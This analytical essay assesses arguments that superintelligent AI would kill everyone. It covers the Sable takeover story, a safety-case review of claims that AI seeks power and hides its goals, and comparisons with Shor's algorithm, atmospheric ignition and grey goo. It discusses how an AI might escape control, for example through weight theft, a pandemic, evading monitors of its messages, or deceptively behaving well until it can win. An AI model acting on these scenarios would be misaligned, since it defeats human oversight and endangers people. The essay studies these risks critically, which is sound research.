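Kraus looks for points in the story where people could have stopped Sable. Its makers could have taken it more seriously when Sable began "thinking in a new language" that their tools could not interpret. Better security would have made it harder to steal the weights, and better laboratory security would have made it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap, fast AI models could have checked Sable's memories and messages for signs of a plot. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and some might help people resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, and that the agents might work together against us. Kraus answers that people might not need perfect control over them to prevent that.

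A defender could fairly object that Kraus treats an illustration as if it were the whole argument, since a superintelligence would look for another route if one were closed. The number of alternatives makes a large difference. Suppose that Sable has to get past ten obstacles, and that each method it tries has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. If it has two methods for each obstacle, its chance of getting past any one of them is 1 − 0.5² = 75%, and its chance of getting past all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If it has five methods for each, its chance of getting past all ten is about 73%. A critic who adds a safeguard to the story and a defender who adds a way round it are in effect disagreeing about how many methods Sable has and how likely each is to work, which the story doesn't specify. The methods also may not be independent, since a failed attempt might alert everyone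 to the next one.

The story's technology again raises the question of technical possibility. Bacteria copy themselves, so physics allows microscopic machines that do, but we do not know how quickly anyone could design a new kind. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use advanced simulations and to extract as much as possible from existing data. Urquhart's complaint about the computation required has some force here. An exact quantum simulation of just 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, can require tracking 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Chemists use approximations instead, and a superintelligence would presumably find better ones, but finding the errors in approximations takes experiments. Kraus accepts that such methods could greatly speed up research, but he doubts that they would make self-copying factories easy to invent, especially for a machine that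 was only moderately superhuman.

Detail makes a story easier to examine because we can question each step. It also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told, although readers often find a detailed story more convincing. The Sable story is useful as a list of places where people's defences might fail. Readers who finish it more certain that everyone will die should ask which step gave them a new reason to think so.

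### Idealisations that are true enough

A simplification that everyone knows is false can still help us understand something. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". Physicists, for example, describe an ideal gas as a collection of points that take up no room and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of ordinary air to within about 1% under everyday conditions. It also explains why a sealed container may burst when it gets hot. The law fails when a gas is cold and compressed enough to turn into a liquid, because the attraction between molecules then becomes important.

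Elgin accepts a convenient falsehood only if it is "true enough" for its purpose, which means that the features it leaves out do not matter to the question. The ideal gas model is true enough for someone inflating a tyre but useless to someone designing a plant that makes liquid nitrogen. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a felicitous falsehood from a useful assumption, which people accept so that they can continue reasoning and which may turn out to be true.

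A perfectly rational agent with one fixed goal is an idealisation of this kind, and some researchers have proved theorems about such agents. The idealisation is true enough to explain why a machine might resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death, but perhaps not to predict what a machine trained on human writing would do, because that machine might have several loosely connected aims.

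With a gas, we can measure how far the idealisation is from the truth. Barrett and colleagues describe four situations, depending on how much we can observe:

- The system exists and engineers can test it thoroughly, so they can measure the error in their idealisations.
- The system exists but nobody can test it in every situation, as with an AI model that millions of people use. The idealisations then have to cover the cases beyond the tests.
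- The system does not exist yet but resembles earlier ones. A regulator who licenses a new design of power station has to rely on experience with similar designs and on well-tested theory.
- The system is unlike anything before it. People have to rely on analogies, historical comparisons and theoretical arguments, and they disagree about the idealisations themselves.

They put superintelligence in the last group. They conclude that most of the evidence about it supports theories about the machine instead of coming from the machine itself. Those who doubt the conclusion can then examine the theories.

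### The argument as an engineer would test it

Barrett and colleagues work mostly on the safety of complex systems. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with the evidence for each step and the objections that might defeat it. Barrett and colleagues wanted to know whether the final decision-maker understands such an argument. To see whether their method could cope with extreme uncertainty, they tried it on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

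They took the book's main claim to be that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe for civilisation, and divided it into four subclaims, all of which must be true:

- Reachable: current techniques can produce superintelligence. AI keeps improving as developers use more computing power and data, and no barrier stops it on the way.
- Unaligned: the resulting system's goals do not fit with human survival. Developers can neither specify its goals exactly nor inspect them, it seeks power because power helps with most goals, and it does not have to hate people to kill them.
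- Overpowers: it gains a decisive advantage over humanity and escapes attempts to contain it.
- Irreversible: people get no second chance after the first lethal failure, and no usable warning, because the system hides its goals until they have lost control.

"Reachable" belongs partly to the existence premise, since it is about whether a superintelligence could come from today's methods. The other three support the conditional premise. Barrett and colleagues then looked for idealisations in the argument and judged whether each was true enough.

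| Idealisation | Verdict of Barrett and colleagues | Their grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable with more computing power and data | A felicitous falsehood about the past, with a possible objection about the future | The trend has held so far, but may not continue all the way to superintelligence |
| Nobody can inspect or list all the goals an AI learns from current training | A felicitous falsehood | The necessary tools do not exist, and tests of behaviour are not enough |
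| AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, has the goal of seeking power | A felicitous falsehood | Training rewards reaching goals, and power helps with that |
| A powerful AI with harmful goals hides them until it is confident of winning | A felicitous falsehood | Today's systems show some awareness of their situation, and revealing such goals would be a poor strategy |

They are probably right to be cautious about the first. The second may not be false, since it seems simply to describe what researchers cannot yet do. Barrett and colleagues add that more theoretical work is needed before anyone can be sure it will stay true.

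Their verdicts on the last two are too generous if the idealisations are meant to support the conclusion that everyone will die. Each verdict is about how we "should" model an AI, and the right model depends on what we want to use the model for. A fire officer who plans a theatre's exits should assume that a fire will break out on a crowded night, but an insurer who assumed this about every theatre would charge far too much. Similarly, engineers who design safeguards would be wise to assume that an AI seeks power and hides that it does. But the book's argument works only if a superintelligence would actually do these things, and the fact that it is sensible to guard against them is not evidence that it would.

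The idealisation about hiding also makes evidence harder to interpret. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, good behaviour cannot reassure us much. That may be the correct conclusion about a system clever enough to fool every test. But a defender still has to say what evidence would count against the claim, or it becomes untestable in the way Brooks complained about. Researchers could, for instance, train harmful goals into a weaker system and check whether their tests detect those goals.

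Barrett and colleagues concluded that the argument can be set out as a safety case and that evidence can be gathered for its parts, but they suspected it would be hard to dismiss every significant objection. If so, nobody could complete the last stage of the case, which is to show that the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Their suspicion is an informed judgement rather than a finding, because they did not list the objections or try to answer them one by one, and their version of the argument was a sketch by a small team that spent 12 weeks on two examples.

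The purpose of the argument also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that the case for the treaty needs two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these claims much less fully in their book. However, countries could leave a treaty if it proved unnecessary, although they would have lost some of the benefits of AI in the meantime. Nobody could undo human extinction, so a government might accept more doubt about the argument than an engineer would accept about the safety of an aircraft.

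When a system is unlike any before it, Barrett and colleagues recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as introducing the technology gradually. Developers might then learn about superintelligence from a series of increasingly strong systems, as Galileo could learn about frictionless motion by rolling balls down increasingly smooth slopes. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would work, arguing in the book's online supplement that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, much as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break between the two. If abilities grow smoothly, each system is a fair guide to the next, and developers have a chance to correct their mistakes, but after a sudden jump in ability the last safe test may reveal very little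 about the first dangerous system.

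## Has reasoning about machines that did not yet exist worked before?

Barrett and colleagues count superintelligence among systems without precedent. People have reasoned about other unprecedented machines, and have had to act on their conclusions before anyone could test them. Three well-documented examples are a quantum computer that could break most internet encryption, an atomic bomb that might have ignited the atmosphere, and a swarm of tiny robots that might have eaten every living thing. The arguments differed greatly in quality, mainly because people knew much more about some of these machines than others.

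### Shor's algorithm

RSA, an encryption system from the 1970s, helps protect websites, payments and software updates. Each user publishes a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who works out the primes can read the user's messages. Computers multiply primes easily, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from a product of 2,048 binary digits (about 617 decimal digits), the size known as RSA-2048.

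In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Nobody had built a useful one, and in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* Shor wrote of a "hypothetical quantum computer". He assumed that it obeyed quantum mechanics and carried out certain basic operations reliably.

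His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and write down the remainders. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps.
3. Halve the four and calculate 7² = 49. The numbers on either side are 48 and 50.
4. Find the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15, which is 5. These are the factors.

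If a starting number fails, the user tries another. For an RSA-2048 number, the pattern is usually so long that an ordinary computer would never reach its end. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a vast number of powers in combination. It then makes the possibilities interfere like overlapping waves, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the pattern's length. Shor showed that the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits.

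Shor could prove this without a quantum computer because quantum mechanics, a very well-tested theory, describes exactly what each operation does. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states the attack on RSA-2048 as a theorem that a computer can check, including the resources the quantum computer would need.

The main objection was that real qubits make too many errors. Shor published the first quantum error-correcting code in 1995, and other researchers then proved that a machine with good enough parts could keep its errors under control. A few scientists, including the mathematician Gil Kalai, still expect noise to prevent any large quantum computer from working. If they are right, Shor's conditional is still true, but nobody will ever build the machine it describes.

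### How large the machine must be

Because Shor's machine has a precise description, researchers can estimate its size. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) assumed that one in every 1,000 operations goes wrong. The calculation needs billions of operations, so engineers would have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. Gidney and Ekerå concluded that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours.

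Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept the same assumptions about the hardware but found a way to do the calculation with fewer qubits. His design has 1,280 logical qubits in dense storage, each made of 430 physical qubits, and 131 in active use, each made of 1,352. Another 170,352 physical qubits form the region that carries out the operations. The total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounded up to a million. He also rounded up the running time, from about five days to a week.

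Some later estimates are lower, but they are for different hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a design called Pinnacle, in which each qubit connects to ten others instead of four. The estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) is for cat qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

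| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle design | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Pappalardo | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |

The lowest estimate depends on qubits that nobody has made. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, these qubits would have to go 100 years without one kind of error. Alice & Bob, the French company behind the design, has managed 44 minutes. If the qubits went about an hour without that error, the machine would need about 45,000 of them.

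Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a search guided by language models to reduce the number of Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, in a design for a quantum computer that nobody has built. Their version needs just under a billion of these gates, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's design, but about 2,400 logical qubits instead of 1,400.

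Even a detailed specification leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) used error rates from real superconducting machines and estimated a median requirement about 4.6 times the usual figure. The upper end of its 90% range was about forty times the lower end.

No machine of the required size exists. Today's devices have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Engineers at the California Institute of Technology have held 6,100 atoms in an array, but the array is not a computer that could run such a calculation, according to UA.News. Shor's conditional has been true for 32 years even though nobody has built the machine. People could use it to predict what a large quantum computer would do, though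 not when one would be built.

### Changing the locks early

Governments and companies are replacing RSA anyway. A spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca summarised the problem in an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until someone has the machine. If the inequality holds, some secrets will come out. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years. A hospital that needs 10 years to change its systems, and whose records must stay private for 20, should start at least 30 years before the machine arrives. It can therefore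 have good reason to start now even if it thinks the machine is decades away.

NIST began asking cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. It plans to discourage the old public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports those dates because he would "prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company. We can't yet say whether the effort was necessary, but people made these plans without having to agree on when such a computer would arrive.

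Showing what a quantum computer could not do is much harder. Shor only had to find one method that worked, whereas the designers of the new standards need every possible attack to fail. They have no proof of that, so they rely on the fact that experts have tried for years without success. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

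Two of the 2024 standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on these problems, with results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier methods once the problem is large enough.

The size at which one method becomes faster than another can be very large. Suppose one method takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes n¹⁰⁰, where n is the size of the problem. At n = 100, the first takes about 10³⁰ steps and the second takes 10²⁰⁰. The second becomes faster only when n is close to 1,000, where both need about 10³⁰⁰ steps. Anthropic's algorithm has a similar drawback. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), breaking today's standards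 with it would take at least 10³⁰¹ operations.

The figure comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers. They advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that they also expect the attack to improve. Anthropic's other three papers strengthened its confidence in lattices without the extra structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. But it said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

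Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards and promised to retire the old methods faster. To allow for mistakes, the review group also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems in which engineers can replace any one method quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

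### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, three years before anyone tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether one might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took his concerns to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. They calculated that the atmosphere could not catch fire this way.

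Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out such a calculation in 1946, in Los Alamos report LA-602. They wrote it a year after the first test, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. Its central idea is that a nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The energy gain comes from fusing nitrogen. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. The reaction dies out as long as the safety factor stays above 1.

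Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of thousands at lower temperatures and about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A fission bomb reaches roughly 100 million degrees, and only near its centre. To make a large enough ball of air that hot, a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The plutonium core in the first test was about nine centimetres across.

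The three physicists calculated the narrow margin of 1.6 using assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released as much energy as any likely reaction could. Later measurements suggest that the nuclei fuse at most half as often as the physicists assumed, which alone would raise the lowest safety factor to at least 3.2.

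"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, but mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. It also called for more research because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

Los Alamos scientists later miscalculated the power of a hydrogen bomb. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15, largely because a form of lithium they had treated as almost inert contributed to the explosion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have argued that, because experts can make such mistakes, an estimate of a very small risk should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. If a proof that puts the risk at zero has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake,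 and the chance of disaster if it does is also 1 in 1,000, the risk is one in a million.

People later disagreed about whether the physicists had accepted a small risk. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the claim that they had to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped it if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe denied that anyone had found such a probability and called ignition "simply impossible".

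The first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, did not ignite the air, and neither have the more than 2,000 explosions since. This may be weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record the opposite result. Later calculations are a better check. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that the oceans could ignite only if seawater had about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Even then, the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons, and the largest ever tested released about 50.

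### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He supposed that each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours, one machine would have become about 69 billion (2³⁶). In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals long before.

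"Grey goo" is a hypothetical swarm of self-replicating nanoscale machines that escapes and consumes the living world. The idea caused much of the public's distrust of nanotechnology and inspired Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, according to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*.

Drexler's arithmetic is right, but nobody had designed the machine. It would have to find energy, break down wood and flesh into usable parts, and get rid of its waste heat. Physics limits some of these processes. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to avoid noticeably warming the atmosphere would take about 20 months to consume all life, so people might have time to respond. But he had to assume that someone could build the replicators.

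Experts could not agree on whether a machine could place atoms one at a time. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that it could not, because its "fingers" would also consist of atoms. They would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they were moving would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the molecules in living cells already assemble complicated structures. Smalley answered that those molecules work in water, which severely limits what they can make. Neither could settle the argument with a calculation the other accepted, because they had not agreed on a design to calculate from.

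Many scientists dismissed the idea of self-replicating nanomachines as science fiction, Physics World reports. In 2004 a report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could build them in the foreseeable future. It directed regulators to the more immediate question of whether inhaling tiny manufactured particles could harm people.

According to Soft Machines, Nordmann supported the physicist Jürgen Altmann's call for a scientific academy to investigate whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was a real possibility. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the theory and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems would work.

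By then Drexler had changed his mind about what the technology required. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, proposed small factories whose machinery is fixed in place and depends on a supply of prepared chemicals. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory, but it could not move around or use plants as raw material. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of runaway machines had "hampered rational public debate" and drawn attention away from more serious issues.

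Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody would make grey goo by accident, since making it would take a difficult and deliberate effort, but they did not show that it was impossible. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* likewise describes it as unlikely but possible. Nobody has built grey goo or Drexler's original machines, so we still don't know what those machines would have done.

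### How the superintelligent agent compares

The arguments about encryption and the atmosphere began with a precise description and a theory that other experts accepted. The argument about grey goo began mostly with a list of things the machine could do. Arguments about a superintelligent agent are more like the grey goo argument in this respect.

| | Code-breaking quantum computer | Air-igniting bomb | Grey goo | Superintelligent agent |
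|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people specify it | By its operations | By its heat and the reactions in air | Mostly by what it can do | By what it can do |
| Accepted theory of how it would behave | Quantum mechanics | Nuclear physics | Only for limits such as heat | None |
| What people could study beforehand | Small quantum computers | Nuclear reactions in the laboratory | Living cells | Today's AI systems |
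| Could people recover from the worst outcome? | Yes, though leaked secrets stay leaked | No | No | No |

Shor derived what a quantum computer could do from how it works. Bostrom defines superintelligence by what it can do and leaves open how it works. Nobody can list its parts the way Gidney listed the parts of his machine.

Cryptographers share a problem with anyone who wants to keep a superintelligence under control. Both have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. This is a good reason to test safeguards for years, use several different kinds and make them easy to replace, but it doesn't show that they will fail. For example, nobody has broken ML-KEM, even though it hasn't been proved secure.

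The atomic bomb is the closest match for the stakes, since in both cases people need an answer before the first full-scale test. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate every danger and still conclude that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, which made their conclusion stronger. Exaggerating a superintelligence's abilities weakens the conclusion that it would kill everyone. Supporting that conclusion requires assuming the least dangerous realistic agent and showing that a catastrophe still follows.

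Accepted physics ruled out a burning atmosphere, but the known physical limits on computing are too loose to rule out a dangerous superintelligence. At room temperature, the laws of thermodynamics require a computer to use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information. A data centre that uses one gigawatt could therefore erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits per second. If a program as capable as a person needs 10¹⁴ operations per second and each operation erases 1,000 bits, the limit would still allow about 3 trillion copies. Real computers fall far short of this limit, so the obstacles to superintelligence are engineering problems, which are much harder to calculate.

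Good's intelligence explosion resembles Drexler's copying machines more closely. Both rely on growth that feeds itself, and both need a reason to think it would continue long enough to matter. Drexler's machines would run out of chemicals. A self-improving machine might run out of computing power, or find each improvement harder than the last, a difficulty Benthall calls recalcitrance.

Phoenix and Drexler's revision also raises the question of whether companies could get what they want from a safer design than an AI agent. A factory that can't move may be as profitable as one that can. But an AI system without goals of its own may not be as useful as an agent, since many customers want a machine that can carry out long tasks without help. If agents are more profitable, companies have a reason to build the dangerous kind on purpose, whereas nobody had a reason to build grey goo.

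Grey goo is also a poor guide because nobody had an early version of Drexler's machine to experiment on, whereas AI researchers can study working systems that already plan, write programs and sometimes deceive people.

We can't infer from these cases how often such reasoning succeeds, because they are famous examples and not a random sample. The record would look worse if it included the physicist Frank Donahoe's 1969 warning in *Nature* that "polywater", supposedly a new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth into more of itself. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Adding the safety studies for the Large Hadron Collider, which correctly predicted that the machine would not destroy the Earth, would make the record look better. To find the success rate, a historian would have to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

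## What evidence is there that a superintelligent agent will be built?

Shor showed what a quantum computer could do without giving any evidence that someone would build one. Arguments about what a superintelligent agent would do likewise don't show that one will be built, so anyone who concludes from them that catastrophe is coming has to support that premise separately.

A person who offers that support is no longer merely assuming the agent. Floridi compared superintelligence to an inheritance from an unknown relative, and such support is like a letter from the relative's solicitor. Floridi could argue that the support is flawed, but he could no longer say that none has been offered.

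### The intelligence explosion

For decades the main support for the premise was Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the argument in 2010, and Bostrom did so in 2014. Put together, it goes like this:

1. People will build an AI system at least as good as the best human researchers at designing AI.
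2. That system can design one better than itself.
3. The better system can do the same, and the improvements do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.
4. Each generation arrives soon after the last, and nothing stops the process for many generations.
5. So a system far more intelligent than any human will exist soon after the first one.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at design. Chalmers saw that step 3 needed a defence, and proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bostrom put the issue as a formula:

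rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does this work itself, optimisation power grows as the system improves, so the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes.

Suppose an AI system does all the research on its own successor, and a system twice as capable does twice as much research per month. The first doubling of capability takes 12 months. The table shows what happens if each later doubling needs the same amount of research as the one before, or more.

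| Research each doubling needs, compared with the last | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 6 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 10 years |
| Four times as much | 24 months | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the system about 1,000 times as capable. In the top two rows, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If this continued, the system would become infinitely capable within about four years, so something would have to stop the growth. The top row corresponds to a model of Bostrom's in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, as in the third row. *Don't Fear the Reaper* adds the possibility that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Growth is then linear, as in the bottom row, and there is no explosion.

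### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to suppose that AI will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. He thinks such growth is so unusual that defenders of the hypothesis need excellent evidence for it, and that rapid growth usually slows down. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would be infinite by 2026, but growth slowed and the population is now about 8 billion.

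Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer hardware's capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, but only because companies put far more people and money into the research as its productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

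The fall does not by itself rule out an explosion. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took only about 14% more research than the one before. That figure lies between the first two rows of the table, where growth speeds up. Thorstad therefore needs the further claim that doubling a machine's hardware does not double its ability to do research.

One argument is that machine intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

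However, whether a gain looks linear can depend on the scale. On chess's Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. Thorstad is right that defenders need a measure of intelligence on which "a thousand times more" has a clear meaning, but his own argument also needs such a measure.

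His remaining reasons are about obstacles. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest. Physics also limits chips, which already produce dangerous amounts of heat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

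*Don't Fear the Reaper* applies similar reasoning to prediction, which is useful for almost any goal. A system can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. After that, improving its predictions requires better data, which it has to collect from the world.

These obstacles are good reason to expect growth to stop somewhere, but it could stop well above human ability. If a bottleneck limited AI research to ten times its present speed, an infinite explosion would be impossible, but a decade of progress could still happen in a year.

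Thorstad's strongest objections are to the positive case for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supported his claim about proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the two differed only a little in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

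Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI systems would be easy to improve. He argued that an AI system could absorb the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom suggested that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad says this restates the hope for superintelligence without supporting it. Bostrom also used Moore's law to suggest that recalcitrance falls as systems improve. That inference assumes that research effort stayed roughly constant, but it did not.

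So neither Chalmers nor Bostrom showed that an intelligence explosion would happen, but the premise that a superintelligent agent will be built doesn't depend on one. It would still be true if companies reached superintelligence after forty years of ordinary progress, although people would have had much longer to prepare.

### A weaker hypothesis

Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics of the singularity hypothesis. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that assumes much less about growth, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and is less exposed to the usual objections. It also defends strong growth with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when it would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position.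 It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

Even a short burst of progress could matter. Suppose AI made ten years of progress in one year and then returned to its normal pace. If a government started work on a law when the burst began and took three years to pass it, AI would have made 12 years' worth of progress by then. Thorstad's objections have much less force against a short burst. He grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know.

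The size of the burst would depend partly on whether twice as many copies of an AI researcher would do twice as much research. Sceptics point out that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots, and that asking a chatbot the same question five times doesn't produce ideas five times as good. But copies could learn different specialities. And a company that hires thousands of people has to accept weaker candidates as it grows, whereas the thousandth copy is as able as the first. Reasoning alone can't settle this, and until recently there was little to measure.

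### What today's systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

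Thorstad complained in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. Time horizons are the best candidate so far, because they measure what systems achieve instead of what goes into them. At the present rate, it would be under ten months before models could do tasks that take a person a working month, and just under two years before they could do tasks that take a working year. But companies have also been increasing their spending very rapidly, so the trend does not show that machines are driving their own improvement or that the growth will last.

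Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how uncertain the measurements are. In January she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. But METR had so few long tasks that its estimate for that model ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

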